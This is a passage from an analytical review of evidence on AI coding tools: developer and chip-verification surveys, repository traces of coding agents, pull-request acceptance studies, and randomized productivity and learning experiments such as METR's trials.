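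No newer annual DORA survey seems to have replaced these results. Harvey (2026), in *AI is an Amplifier*, still relied on the 2025 data when he told a London conference that teams had to get past bottlenecks such as code review. DORA did publish a report on the financial return from AI in May 2026. According to the podcast notes to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), the report describes productivity dipping for one to three months after a team adopts AI before it rises. If so, a survey taken during a rapid switch to agents could make the agents look less useful than they later prove to be. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery*, writes that teams in a recent JetBrains report on software delivery also described pressure on reviewers and worries about reliability.

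### Who answers

None of these surveys drew a random sample of the world's developers. Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so its most engaged users are more likely to see the invitation, as Waters (2026) notes in a review of the 2025 results. A large sample does not correct for this. If people who use AI were twice as likely to answer as people who don't, a survey result of 83% would correspond to a true share of 71%. If they were half as likely to answer, the same result would correspond to a true share of 91%.

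These surveys may overstate or understate AI use, depending on who responds. A survey about AI probably attracts people who like AI, as the organisers of the *State of Web Dev AI survey*, reposted by beSpacific, warn about their own results. Their respondents put the AI-generated share of their code at 56% on average, up from 28% in 2025. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 64% of respondents said they visited the site less for simple questions now that AI could answer them, so the heaviest AI users may have become the least likely to see the survey. Fewer than half of the respondents to that survey answered the question about trust, compared with 68% in 2025.

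JetBrains offers its developer survey in eight languages and sets quotas so that each region's share of responses matches its estimated share of developers. It then weights the answers to match the developer population by region, employment status and programming language, and to avoid over-representing people who know JetBrains products. These steps should make the results more representative than a raw count. They cannot remove a bias towards AI users within each group, because nobody knows the true number of AI users to weight against.

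The organisers also have commercial interests. JetBrains and Google sell AI tools for developers, while Stack Overflow licenses its human-written answers to AI companies and so benefits if people think that AI needs a trustworthy source. The surveys' questions and tables are usually more informative than their headlines. Surveys of narrower groups, such as DX's customers or Anthropic's staff, avoid some of the recruitment problem but describe only those groups.

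### Chip verification engineers

The evidence on chip engineers comes mostly from a 2026 survey that Siemens EDA ran with the Wilson Research Group. It covered 320 participants who worked on custom chips and 284 who worked on FPGAs, which are chips with logic that can be reconfigured after manufacture. Each participant described the design and verification work on their most important current project. The survey found that 82.8% used AI beyond pilot projects but 9.0% called it broadly integrated, which suggests that most projects use AI for some verification tasks but not others.

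Siemens EDA defined AI very broadly, including older machine-learning methods and optimization techniques as well as generative AI. A team could count as an AI user because its simulation software used machine learning to choose the tests most likely to expose a fault, even if none of its engineers had ever used a language model. The 82.8% figure therefore does not measure how many chip engineers use the kind of assistant that software developers use. It also covers only verification, not the use of AI to write RTL or lay out circuits.

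The most common use was debugging, in which an engineer traces a wrong output in a simulation back to its cause. A failure can produce a long log and may come from the design, the testbench or the specification, so a tool that narrows down the possible causes can save a lot of reading. Participants also used AI to write testbenches and tests, and to analyse coverage, which records the parts and behaviours of a design that the tests have exercised. If coverage shows that no test filled a memory buffer, for instance, the team needs one that does. The benefits participants reported most often were higher productivity and faster debugging, but Siemens EDA did not check these claims against project records.

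The main barriers were integration with existing tools, data availability and quality, and trust in the results or the ability to explain them. Siemens EDA concludes that teams should connect their separate AI tools into larger workflows, which may be good advice but would also help Siemens sell software.

First-silicon success fell from 14.4% of custom-chip participants in 2024 to 5% in 2026, but this alone does not show that AI caused the fall. The two years are comparable because the organisers used the same recruitment method in both, though Siemens EDA advises caution with figures from before 2024, when the method changed. In a random sample of 320 participants, a true rate of 5% would normally produce a result between 3% and 8%. The fall is therefore probably too large to be chance, but a shift towards participants with harder projects could explain part of it.

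Even a real fall in first-silicon success would not by itself show what effect AI had. Success was already declining, and the organisers first published data on AI use in 2026, so there are no earlier figures for comparison. Chips take years to develop, so engineers wrote the specifications and much of the code for many of these designs before the current tools existed. Over the same period, designs gained more processors, firmware and security features, all of which add ways for a chip to fail. Teams with the hardest chips may also be the keenest to try AI, which would make AI look harmful even if it had prevented some faults. A fair test would compare similar projects that used AI to different degrees, but the published figures combine all projects.

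### Use in the two professions

AI use is widespread in both professions, but the similarity between the figures, 83% for Stack Overflow's respondents and 82.8% for chip verification, is a coincidence. Software developers described their own habits, while chip engineers described a project's workflow. A project may therefore count as a user even if only one engineer in a team of thirty uses AI to sort failed simulations.

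Depth of use is harder to compare. JetBrains found that 68% of developers use agents daily, but a software team could use agents every day and still leave planning, review and deployment to people. Stack Overflow's task figures suggest that many teams do this. If asked whether AI was broadly integrated from specification to release, far fewer than 68% of software teams might say yes. None of these surveys asked both professions the same question.

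Engineers in both fields hesitate to trust AI when they cannot easily check its work. Checks take longer in chip design and missed errors cost more, so the same level of trust would justify less use of AI there. The cost of AI seems to be a smaller obstacle. Siemens EDA did not find it to be a main barrier, and the share of Stack Overflow respondents who considered the cost of agents a barrier fell from 53% in 2025 to 38% in April 2026.

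## What usage logs and code repositories show about the tasks handed over

Researchers can study which tasks developers give to AI without surveying them, because coding agents leave traces in the projects they work on and the companies that sell agents keep session logs. Public repositories cover many products and millions of changes, but they contain mostly finished work. Session logs also contain requests, corrections and failed attempts, but a set of logs usually covers only one product.

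### Traces of agents in public code

Many agents read standing instructions from a file in the project, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code or AGENTS.md, which began with Codex and is now used by many agents. Some agents add their name to the commit message, as Claude Code does with a line that begins "Co-Authored-By: Claude". Others put their name at the start of the name of a branch, which is a separate version of the code for work in progress. Robbes and colleagues searched for 196 such signs of 63 agents. They checked about 400 each of files, commits and pull requests by hand and found that about 1% were clear false alarms.

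A trace is therefore good evidence that someone used an agent, but a missing trace is only weak evidence that nobody did. Claude Code has a setting that switches off its co-author line, Codex doesn't sign its commits, and some developers let an agent write the code but make the commit themselves. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the editor Visual Studio Code changed its default for naming Copilot as co-author in three consecutive releases. A sudden rise in commits that name Copilot could therefore come from a new default rather than from more use.

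Estimates of agent use also depend on which traces researchers search for. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched an archive of more than 180 million repositories. In the October 2025 version they found 850,157 commits with traces of Claude Code, but a search for Claude's own account found only 28,154 of them (3.3%). They also compared commits with AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests. Codex had 814,522 pull requests but only 843 recognisable commits, so a study of commits alone would miss almost all of its use. Teams often squash a Codex pull request into a single commit when they merge it, which erases the agent's name. Claude Code usually commits directly and had just 5,137 pull requests, so a study of pull requests alone would miss most of its use.

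A pull request from a person's account may contain an agent's work. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, collected 349,156 pull requests that changed infrastructure code, which sets up servers, networks and access rights. After they removed ordinary bots, 12.3% of the pull requests that seemed to come from people had an agent's signature somewhere in their commits.

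The same methods can overcount. An instruction file may stay in a project long after the team has stopped using the agent. For agents that don't sign commits, Robbes and colleagues attribute all of the author's commits in an agent's pull request to AI, although the developer may have written some of them. A squashed pull request counts as AI-assisted even if the agent wrote only a small part of it. The co-author line looks the same whether the developer rewrote most of the code or never read it.

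*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), a companion paper by Robbes's team, suggested identifying unsigned agent work by its style, including unusually thorough commit messages and emojis. Horikawa and colleagues tested a similar idea on commits from 1,226 long-established repositories. The typical Claude Code message had 73 words, against 10 for a human one, so they removed the signatures and trained detectors on what remained. Only a third of the commits that the best detector flagged were known agent commits. The task was hard partly because signed agent commits made up just 5.9% of the total. Some of the apparent false alarms may also have been unsigned agent work, since "human" here means only that a commit had no recognised signature. Among commits of similar size and message length, the detectors did little better than chance at picking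 out Claude Code.

### How many projects use agents

Robbes and colleagues estimated that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by February 2026. They chose active projects with at least 10 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a like), 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, which excluded most abandoned projects and small experiments.

The lower estimate is a count of 28,418 projects, or 22.2%. Of these, 15,467 contained agents' files or listed them as files to keep out of the shared code. The other 12,951 had neither, but did have recognisable agent commits or pull requests.

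The higher estimate adds projects where agent use went undetected. Only 61% of the projects with agents' files also had recognisable agent commits. If agents' commits are equally hard to recognise in projects without such files, the 12,951 projects found there would be only 61% of the real number, about 21,220. The total would then rise to 36,687 projects, or 28.7%.

This calculation assumes that every project with a file uses an agent. If some teams tried one and stopped, there are fewer hidden users than the higher estimate implies, and even the lower estimate includes some projects that no longer use agents. Robbes and colleagues think undercounting is the bigger problem. They examined 500 projects in which visible agent commits had fallen to zero and found that half had since added or edited an agent's instruction or configuration file, which suggests they were still using agents.

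The estimate is probably too low for late 2026. The researchers listed projects in August 2025, so they missed newer ones, and young projects adopt agents more often. About 26% of the youngest tenth of projects had agents' files, compared with 8% of the oldest tenth. Use was also growing quickly. Khosravani and Mockus identified 315,426 projects with at least one agent commit between December 2025 and April 2026. Excluding ordinary bots, agents' share of commits in these projects rose from 1.6% in December to 6.7% in March. The share across all public projects would be lower, because these projects all used an agent.

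Many projects with traces of agents make little visible use of them. Among those with agents' files, 35% had no recognisable agent commits, and in 19%, agents had contributed to more than a fifth of commits since adoption. Raida and Hou found that the median project in their sample had only one or two agent pull requests between May and July 2025. Usually one person oversaw the agent's work. Larger projects were more likely to have agents' files, but agents tended to account for a smaller share of their commits.

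### What agents' commits contain

Agents' commits are larger than human ones. Robbes and colleagues found that the median AI-assisted commit added 31 lines, against 11 for a human commit, and a quarter of AI-assisted commits added at least 114. AI-assisted commits also deleted slightly more, with a median of 7 lines against 5. Larger commits don't necessarily mean more work, since an agent may put in one commit what a developer would have split across three.

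The researchers classified a random sample of 790 Claude Code commits by purpose. About 36% added features and 30% fixed bugs. Documentation made up 11%, reorganising existing code 10%, routine upkeep 7%, tests 5% and formatting 1%. In an earlier study they cite of human commits, upkeep was the largest group at 31%, and only 17% of commits added features.

The difference may reflect the projects as much as the agents. Young projects have more features to build, and in many older ones simple bots already handle upkeep such as updating outside libraries. The figure for tests is also misleading because each commit received only one label, so an agent's commit that added both a feature and its tests counted only as a feature.

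Khosravani and Mockus found that, even for the same agent, the mix of tasks looks different depending on whether researchers examine pull requests or commits. Devin, Cognition's agent, often works through pull requests but also commits directly. Among work with a standard label, new features made up 45% of its pull requests but 21% of its commits, while bug fixes made up 27% of its pull requests and 46% of its commits.

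The choice of categories also affects the results. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) used software to group 9,428 agent pull requests in Python projects by topic. The most common topics were documentation, dependencies (the outside libraries that a program needs) and tests. They concluded that developers mainly give agents repetitive, well-structured tasks. But they spread new features over topics such as user interfaces, cloud services and new functions, so no single topic could match the 36% that Robbes and colleagues found for features, even if agents did just as much of this work.

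### Which pull requests maintainers accept

*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,156 agent pull requests to open-source projects from December 2024 to July 2025, all of which had a review or comment from someone other than their creator. Maintainers merged 84% of those for routine upkeep and 82% of those for documentation, but only 66% of those for new features or bug fixes and 55% of those meant to make programs faster. Agents may do better work on simple tasks, or maintainers may check documentation less strictly than code changes.

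Pinna and colleagues call the type of task a dominant factor, with merge rates for upkeep and performance work differing by 29 percentage points. The gap between agents was even wider for bug fixes, with maintainers merging 83% of Codex's and 46% of Devin's. This doesn't show that Codex wrote better fixes, because people use the two products in different projects and in different ways. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes, describes a project owner who opened a pull request with Codex's work and merged it himself four minutes later, with no review or comment. A merge like this reflects the owner's opinion of code he had asked for, whereas a stranger's pull request needs someone else's approval.

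Acceptance rates also depend on which pull requests a study includes. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) also found higher acceptance for documentation and upkeep, but it reported an average acceptance rate of 45% for Copilot, whereas Pinna and colleagues reported an overall rate of 68%. They excluded pull requests that were still open, for example, which lower the rate if a study counts them as not accepted.

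In most comparisons, maintainers merge a smaller share of agents' changes than of people's. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) reports merge rates of 76.8% for agents and 82.8% for people. In the Python projects that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied, the rates were about 77% and 85%. The gap is wider for performance work, where *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) reports 54.4% for agents and 73.3% for people. The performance changes that maintainers did merge took a median of 5 hours to be merged when they came from agents and 19 hours when they came from people.

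Barrak and colleagues compared infrastructure pull requests in which only the commits revealed an agent with those that showed no sign of one. Within the same repository, maintainers merged the agents' pull requests 4.0 percentage points less often. Across all repositories, the agents' merge rate was higher, at 87.4% compared with 78.9%, because developers used agents in this way more often in repositories that accept most changes from anyone.

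The disadvantage was larger when a pull request named the agent. Maintainers were 8.4 percentage points less likely to merge it than a human pull request for the same type of change in the same repository. Reviewers may distrust work that carries an agent's name, or developers may check an agent's code more carefully before submitting it under their own name. The study compares existing pull requests, so it cannot separate these explanations. An experiment could do so by showing reviewers the same code with and without the agent's name.

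### Why maintainers reject agents' work

A pull request may be rejected even though its code works, for example because the team fixed the problem another way or because someone opened it only as a test. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read the comments, test results and history of 353 rejected agent pull requests. They found that the agent had clearly failed in 35.7% of them; for example, tests failed or a reviewer commented that the change did not work. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplication or inactivity. The remaining 33.1% had no visible explanation.

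Peralta and colleagues conclude that rejection rates greatly overstate agents' errors. That may be too generous to the agents, because maintainers who close a pull request without explanation may have seen that the code was bad. The agent had failed in 53% of the 236 rejections with a known reason.

Maintainers rejected Devin's pull requests more often than Codex's, but clear failures accounted for only 24% of Devin's rejections, compared with 48% of Codex's. Many of Devin's pull requests ended because of duplication, inactivity or other workflow problems. A team that compared the two agents by rejection rate alone would wrongly attribute some of these rejections to Devin's code.

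Silent rejections are common for performance fixes too. According to *Merged, Not Measured*, maintainers decided on these fixes quickly and mostly without giving a reason. When the researchers reran rejected fixes, most of the claimed improvements did not appear, so at least some of the unexplained decisions were probably right. Maintainers have merged between 53% and 69% of agents' performance fixes each month since May 2025.

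Peralta and colleagues also read 364 merged pull requests. They found no requests for changes and no commits by a reviewer in 79% of them, and one or the other in 15%. Reviewers had intervened in 29 of Copilot's 49 merged pull requests but in only 1 of Codex's 167. The lack of visible corrections may mean that the code was good, that the developer had already corrected it in private, or that nobody read it closely. A merge also doesn't show whether the code caused trouble later.

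### What people do with Claude Code

Much of what developers ask an agent to do never reaches a public repository. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read the transcript of each session and chose the one of nine kinds of work that best described its purpose. Anthropic published combined shares for some of them:

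| Kind of work | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| Fixing something broken | 26% |
| Building something new | 25% |
| Operating software (such as deploying, configuring or monitoring it) | 17% |
| Planning a change, or understanding an existing system | 14% |
| Analysing data, or writing documents and presentations | 13% |
| Testing code, or directing other agents and automated processes | 5% |

Over seven months, bug fixing fell from 33% to 19% of sessions, while operating software rose from 14% to 21%, and data analysis and writing together rose from about 10% to 20%. The number of bug-fixing sessions may still have grown, because the total number of sessions was probably rising. Bug fixing's share may have fallen because newer models make fewer mistakes that need a separate session, or because they fix more bugs during sessions that are counted as building. New kinds of users probably contributed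 too. The fastest-growing occupations outside software were management, sales and law, and users who want a report, for example, have less code to fix.

The growth in operating software does not necessarily conflict with Stack Overflow's survey, in which only 20% of respondents used AI to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. Anthropic counted sessions rather than people, and its category also includes jobs such as configuring a program on one's own computer, where a mistake would affect no customers.

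Anthropic checked the model's labels against automatic records. More than 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or changing code had added or deleted lines. This suggests that the broad categories are sound, but it doesn't show that the labels reliably separate building from fixing, since both change code. Anthropic acknowledges that the labels are hard to verify because many sessions are too long and complex for people to label reliably.

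### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic also used a model to list the meaningful decisions in each session and label each one as made by the person or by Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished), and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions (such as which files to change and which commands to run).

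A typical session had about four prompts from the user, and each led to around ten actions by Claude, such as reading a file or running a test. Claude took about eight actions per prompt when the user made most of the execution decisions and about sixteen when Claude made most of the planning decisions.

These percentages weight every decision equally, so a person who makes only a few might still make the most important ones. The transcripts also omit anything the user decided beforehand, for example in a meeting, so people's true share of the planning may be higher.

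However, these figures may overstate the share of decisions people make across all use of Claude Code. Anthropic left out non-interactive sessions, in which no person exchanges messages with the agent, such as when another program starts it. Anthropic says these sessions make up a substantial share of activity. Claude probably makes more of the decisions in them, since nobody is there to steer it.

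### Expertise and success

Sessions went better when the user seemed to know the subject. The model rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, regardless of job title. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner. An accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert if she knew exactly which rules an account-checking script had to follow.

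Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the model classified the user's goal as achieved and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's confirmation. Novices met this standard in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher met it in 28% to 33%. Under the looser standard of at least partial success, the figures were 77% for novices and 91% to 92% for the other users. These comparisons adjust for the kind of work, its estimated value, its subject, the month and whether the user worked in software.

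When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Each prompt from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with 5 for novices.

Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, and everyone else did 29% of the time. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, although Anthropic notes that managers may be more likely to confirm that they got what they wanted.

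The link between expertise and success is partly built into the method, because both ratings come from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. The model might have rated users as less expert when a session went badly for reasons beyond their control. Novices may also be less likely to run tests or make commits, so they could succeed without leaving the evidence that a verified success requires. This could partly explain why they met that strict standard only about half as often as users rated intermediate or higher. Anthropic also could not see whether anyone used the code after the session ended.

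### Estimating time saved from transcripts

In February 2026, METR used agent transcripts to estimate time savings of about 1.5x to 13x for seven of its staff. Transcripts don't record how long the work would have taken without AI, so METR had a language model guess.

GPT-4o first shortened each transcript by summarising Claude's actions, but kept the changes to the code. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the same successful results. METR instructed GPT-5 to give no credit for failed or abandoned work, for setting up agents, or for fixing trivial bugs that the agent had introduced and an experienced engineer would have avoided.

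GPT-5 estimated how long the results would have taken by hand, and METR divided this estimate by the time the person had spent, counted in ten-minute windows. If someone typed messages in twelve windows in a day, which count as two hours, and GPT-5's estimate was eight hours, the time savings factor for that day would be 4.

To test the model's estimates, METR compared them with 34 estimates by its staff. The model's were typically within a factor of two or three of the human ones, which is accurate enough to distinguish a saving of 1x from one of 10x, but not 3x from 4x. The two sets had a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. But most of the model's estimates were too long, and errors in the same direction do not cancel out when averaged.

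Some of the excess comes from how the model assessed the transcripts. It tended to count a task as successful if the user closed the session without complaint. It also assessed each transcript separately, so if a user gave up on one session and started again in another, it could count the same task twice. Its estimates were based on an engineer who was experienced but not a specialist, whereas METR's staff mostly do work they specialise in and would have finished sooner.

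Even a perfect estimate would overstate the savings on a whole week's work, because people use an agent for jobs where they expect it to help, including some they would otherwise have skipped. Several staff members estimated their own savings for a few days, and each estimate was lower than the average METR had calculated for that person. These estimates may still be too high, as developers' own estimates were in METR's first experiment.

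METR regards its results as only a soft upper bound. It suggests checking the method against a randomized experiment in which people do some of the work without AI, so researchers can measure how long that work takes instead of guessing.

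## Randomized experiments on speed and learning

In a randomized experiment, researchers randomly choose which developers may use AI, or on which tasks they may use it. Keen users and easy tasks should then be about equally common with and without AI, so a large difference in results is probably due to AI. A small experiment can still mislead by chance, so researchers report a 95% confidence interval, a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If the range includes zero, AI may have made no difference.

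### A small web server in 2022

The most widely quoted result comes from an experiment run in May and June 2022, just before Copilot went on general sale. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) hired 95 freelance programmers on Upwork and gave 45 of them, chosen at random, access to Copilot. Everyone had to write a toy web server in JavaScript, a program that reads a request for a file and returns either the file or an error. Participants could see the twelve automatic tests their program had to pass and could search the web for help. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour down to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

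Participants who finished took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it, which is 55.8% less time, or a speedup of 2.3 times. The confidence interval runs from 21% to 89% less time, so the true speedup could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 9. The averages cover only the 35 people in each group who completed the experiment and leave out the other 25 participants.

Copilot seemed to help programmers most if they had less experience, coded for more hours a day or were between 25 and 44. The finding about experience just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Participants underestimated the tool, guessing on average that it raised their productivity by 35%. People who had only watched a one-minute video about it guessed the same.

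*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on building software by prompting an AI, found that its sources repeated the 55% figure more than any other productivity number.

The figure has been cited much more broadly than the experiment can support. The task was short and self-contained, with tests that showed when the work was finished. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which sell Copilot.

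### Copilot at three companies

Larger trials followed inside companies, where developers did their normal work. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses three trials that the companies designed and ran themselves. In each trial, the company randomly chose who could use Copilot first.

| Company | Start | Developers analysed | How access worked |
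|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | September 2022 | 1,521 | About half received an invitation |
| Accenture | July 2023 | 316 | About 61% received an invitation and training |
| Unnamed electronics manufacturer | Autumn 2023 | 3,030 | Teams received invitations in random order, up to six weeks apart |

Many developers ignored the invitation. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminders in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5%. Comparing invited and uninvited developers would understate Copilot's effect on its users, so Cui and colleagues divided the difference in output between the groups by the difference in their use of Copilot. For example, if an invitation raises average output by 4% and the share of users by 20 percentage points, the estimated gain per user is 20%. The method assumes that the invitation changed output only by leading people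 to use Copilot.

The main measure was the number of pull requests per week. In the version published in *Management Science* in 2026, Cui and colleagues combine the three trials and estimate that using Copilot increased this number by 26%. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%. The estimate is uncertain partly because output varied greatly. In most weeks, a typical developer at these companies completed no pull requests.

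The appendix shows that the result depends on combining the data. Cui and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on pull requests at Microsoft or Accenture, separately or together, in the months before the uninvited developers gained access. Microsoft's trial ended early because developers without Copilot began asking for it. Accenture had also abandoned an earlier trial after layoffs removed 42% of the participants. The remaining data from that trial suggested 39% fewer pull requests with Copilot, but the estimate was so uncertain that a sizeable gain was also possible. Cui and colleagues left the abandoned trial out of the main estimate because they did not know when its control group had started using Copilot.

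As in the web-server experiment, less experienced people seemed to gain more. MIT Sloan, where Demirer works, puts the gain at 27% to 39% for recent hires and junior developers and 8% to 13% for senior ones. The gain for senior developers was not statistically significant, and all these figures come from Microsoft, the only company that supplied data on seniority. Newer staff were also more likely to adopt Copilot. Across the three companies, 30% to 40% of engineers never tried it.

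### Experienced developers on their own projects

METR designed its early-2025 trial to avoid two weaknesses of this earlier work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) argued in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that writing a basic web server is unlike most software work, and that such a server probably resembles many programs in a model's training data. They also considered pull request counts an unreliable measure of work done. Their trial used real tasks that developers had defined before learning whether they could use AI.

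The 16 participants regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, each had worked on their project for five years, and the project had more than a million lines of code. One of them, Domenic Denicola, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. METR paid participants $150 an hour.

Each developer listed bugs to fix, features to add and other jobs, splitting larger jobs into pieces of at most two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or prohibit generative AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used the Cursor editor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. In both conditions, they recorded their screens, submitted the work for the project's normal review, and reported how long they had spent, including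 time on corrections after review.

Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it. Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed, with an interval of 2% to 39%, after Becker and colleagues used the developers' own forecasts to correct for task difficulty. Without this correction, the difference was 34%, but the forecasts suggested that the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder.

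The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts were even further off, with 34 economists predicting a 39% cut on average and 54 machine-learning specialists predicting 38%. The developers misjudged the effect of AI even though the tasks they expected to take longer usually did. The freelancers in the web-server experiment, by contrast, had underestimated their gain, so subtracting a fixed amount from every self-reported gain would be wrong.

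### Why the developers may have been slower

The slowdown is surprising because participants were free not to use AI on any task. They may have misjudged when it would help, and Becker and colleagues list this over-optimism among five likely causes. Another is that the developers knew their projects so well that they had little to learn from AI. They slowed down more on the kinds of task they knew best.

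The other three likely causes concern the AI. Developers said it performed worse in large, complex codebases and lacked unwritten knowledge, such as which odd behaviour the project's users depend on. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code.

In screen recordings of 74 tasks, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it, and were idle slightly more often. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9% of their time and waiting took 4%.

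Critics often say that the participants were inexperienced with the tools. Only 44% had used Cursor before, although 93% had used language models. Becker and colleagues reply that people with Cursor experience slowed down by a similar amount, and that developers did not clearly improve over their first 30 to 50 hours of use. An unfamiliar editor does not seem to explain the result either, since developers who used similar editors in both conditions still took 24% longer with AI.

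Developers may also have produced more or better work when they had AI. They wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour, which could mean that they took on larger versions of their tasks. But those who said their tasks had grown were slowed down less than the others, and the quality of the pull requests appeared similar with and without AI. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have accepted slower work because it was easier.

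Participants might also have used AI too much because they were in an experiment about AI. Some said they had, but their slowdown was similar to that of people who reported normal use. The researchers found only three cases of cheating in 54 recordings of work meant to be done without AI.

Most of these replies rely on small subsets of an already small dataset. Becker and colleagues warn that their data cannot establish individual causes, and a comparison of, say, seven experienced Cursor users with nine new ones could easily miss a real difference. The overall slowdown is better supported because it appeared across several ways of measuring and analysing the times. But the lower end of its interval is 2%, so the true slowdown may have been slight.

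The result applies to a narrow setting, and Becker and colleagues say it is compatible with large speedups on new projects or unfamiliar code. They also expected better tools to help even these developers, since agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution but left out documentation or important tests. In a progress report, METR (2025) described the finding as a snapshot of early-2025 AI.

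### The follow-up of late 2025

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, as developers were adopting agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten of the original participants returned and 47 new ones joined. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some of which were smaller and newer than those in the first trial.

| Trial and participants | Task time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
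| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR reported the later results as a "speedup" of -18% and -4%. These figures are changes in completion time, so both mean that tasks took less time with AI, although a reader could easily take them for slowdowns. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, corrected posts that overstated the study as evidence of an 18% productivity boost. Both intervals include zero, and METR considered the data unreliable.

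The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. One compared it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. Participants could choose which tasks to submit, and 30% to 50% of them said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Another developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20.

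Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Six take two hours each with or without AI, and the other four each take four hours by hand but one hour with AI. Using AI would reduce the total from 28 hours to 16, a fall of 43%. If she submits only the first six tasks, the experiment will show no time saved, because random assignment covers only the tasks she submitted. The experiment would also underestimate the savings if the developers who gain most from AI did not take part.

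METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the time saved. This assumes that developers have some idea of where AI helps them most. They were wrong about the average effect in the first trial, so AI might have helped less than they expected on some of the tasks they held back. Still, a developer is unlikely to mistake a 20-hour task for a 2-hour one, and METR's conversations with participants suggested that AI was helping more than it had a year earlier.

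Refusal to work without AI also caused problems after tasks were randomly assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers abandon the longest of these tasks, work without AI looks faster than it is. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to accept the restriction. Part of the apparent change between the two trials may therefore come from who took part and which tasks they submitted.

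### Learning a new library

An assistant can also affect how much a developer learns from a task. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with 52 people who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio. Half could use a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

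The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. The published statistics imply an interval of about 1 to 7 points for this difference. Shen and Tamkin describe the gap as 17%, although 4.15 points is about 15% of the total. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to solve them on their own, which probably gave them useful practice.

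AI did not make participants significantly faster. Some of those with AI spent up to 11 minutes in total on their questions to the assistant. However, everyone with AI finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time. It is unknown how long those four would have needed.

The experiment was also a poor test of speed because the researchers had made the tasks easier to do without AI. In a pilot with 20 people, the AI group was significantly faster, partly because the others struggled with ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin wanted to study how people learn Trio, so they added syntax hints to the main experiment.

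How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Relied on it more and more | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly debug or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
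| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These differences are weaker evidence than the main result, because participants chose how to use the assistant. Someone who asks about concepts may be more curious or already know more, and might have scored well in any group. The groups are also very small. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it could not show whether the gap would last or close once people had used Trio for a few weeks.

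### Agents and understanding

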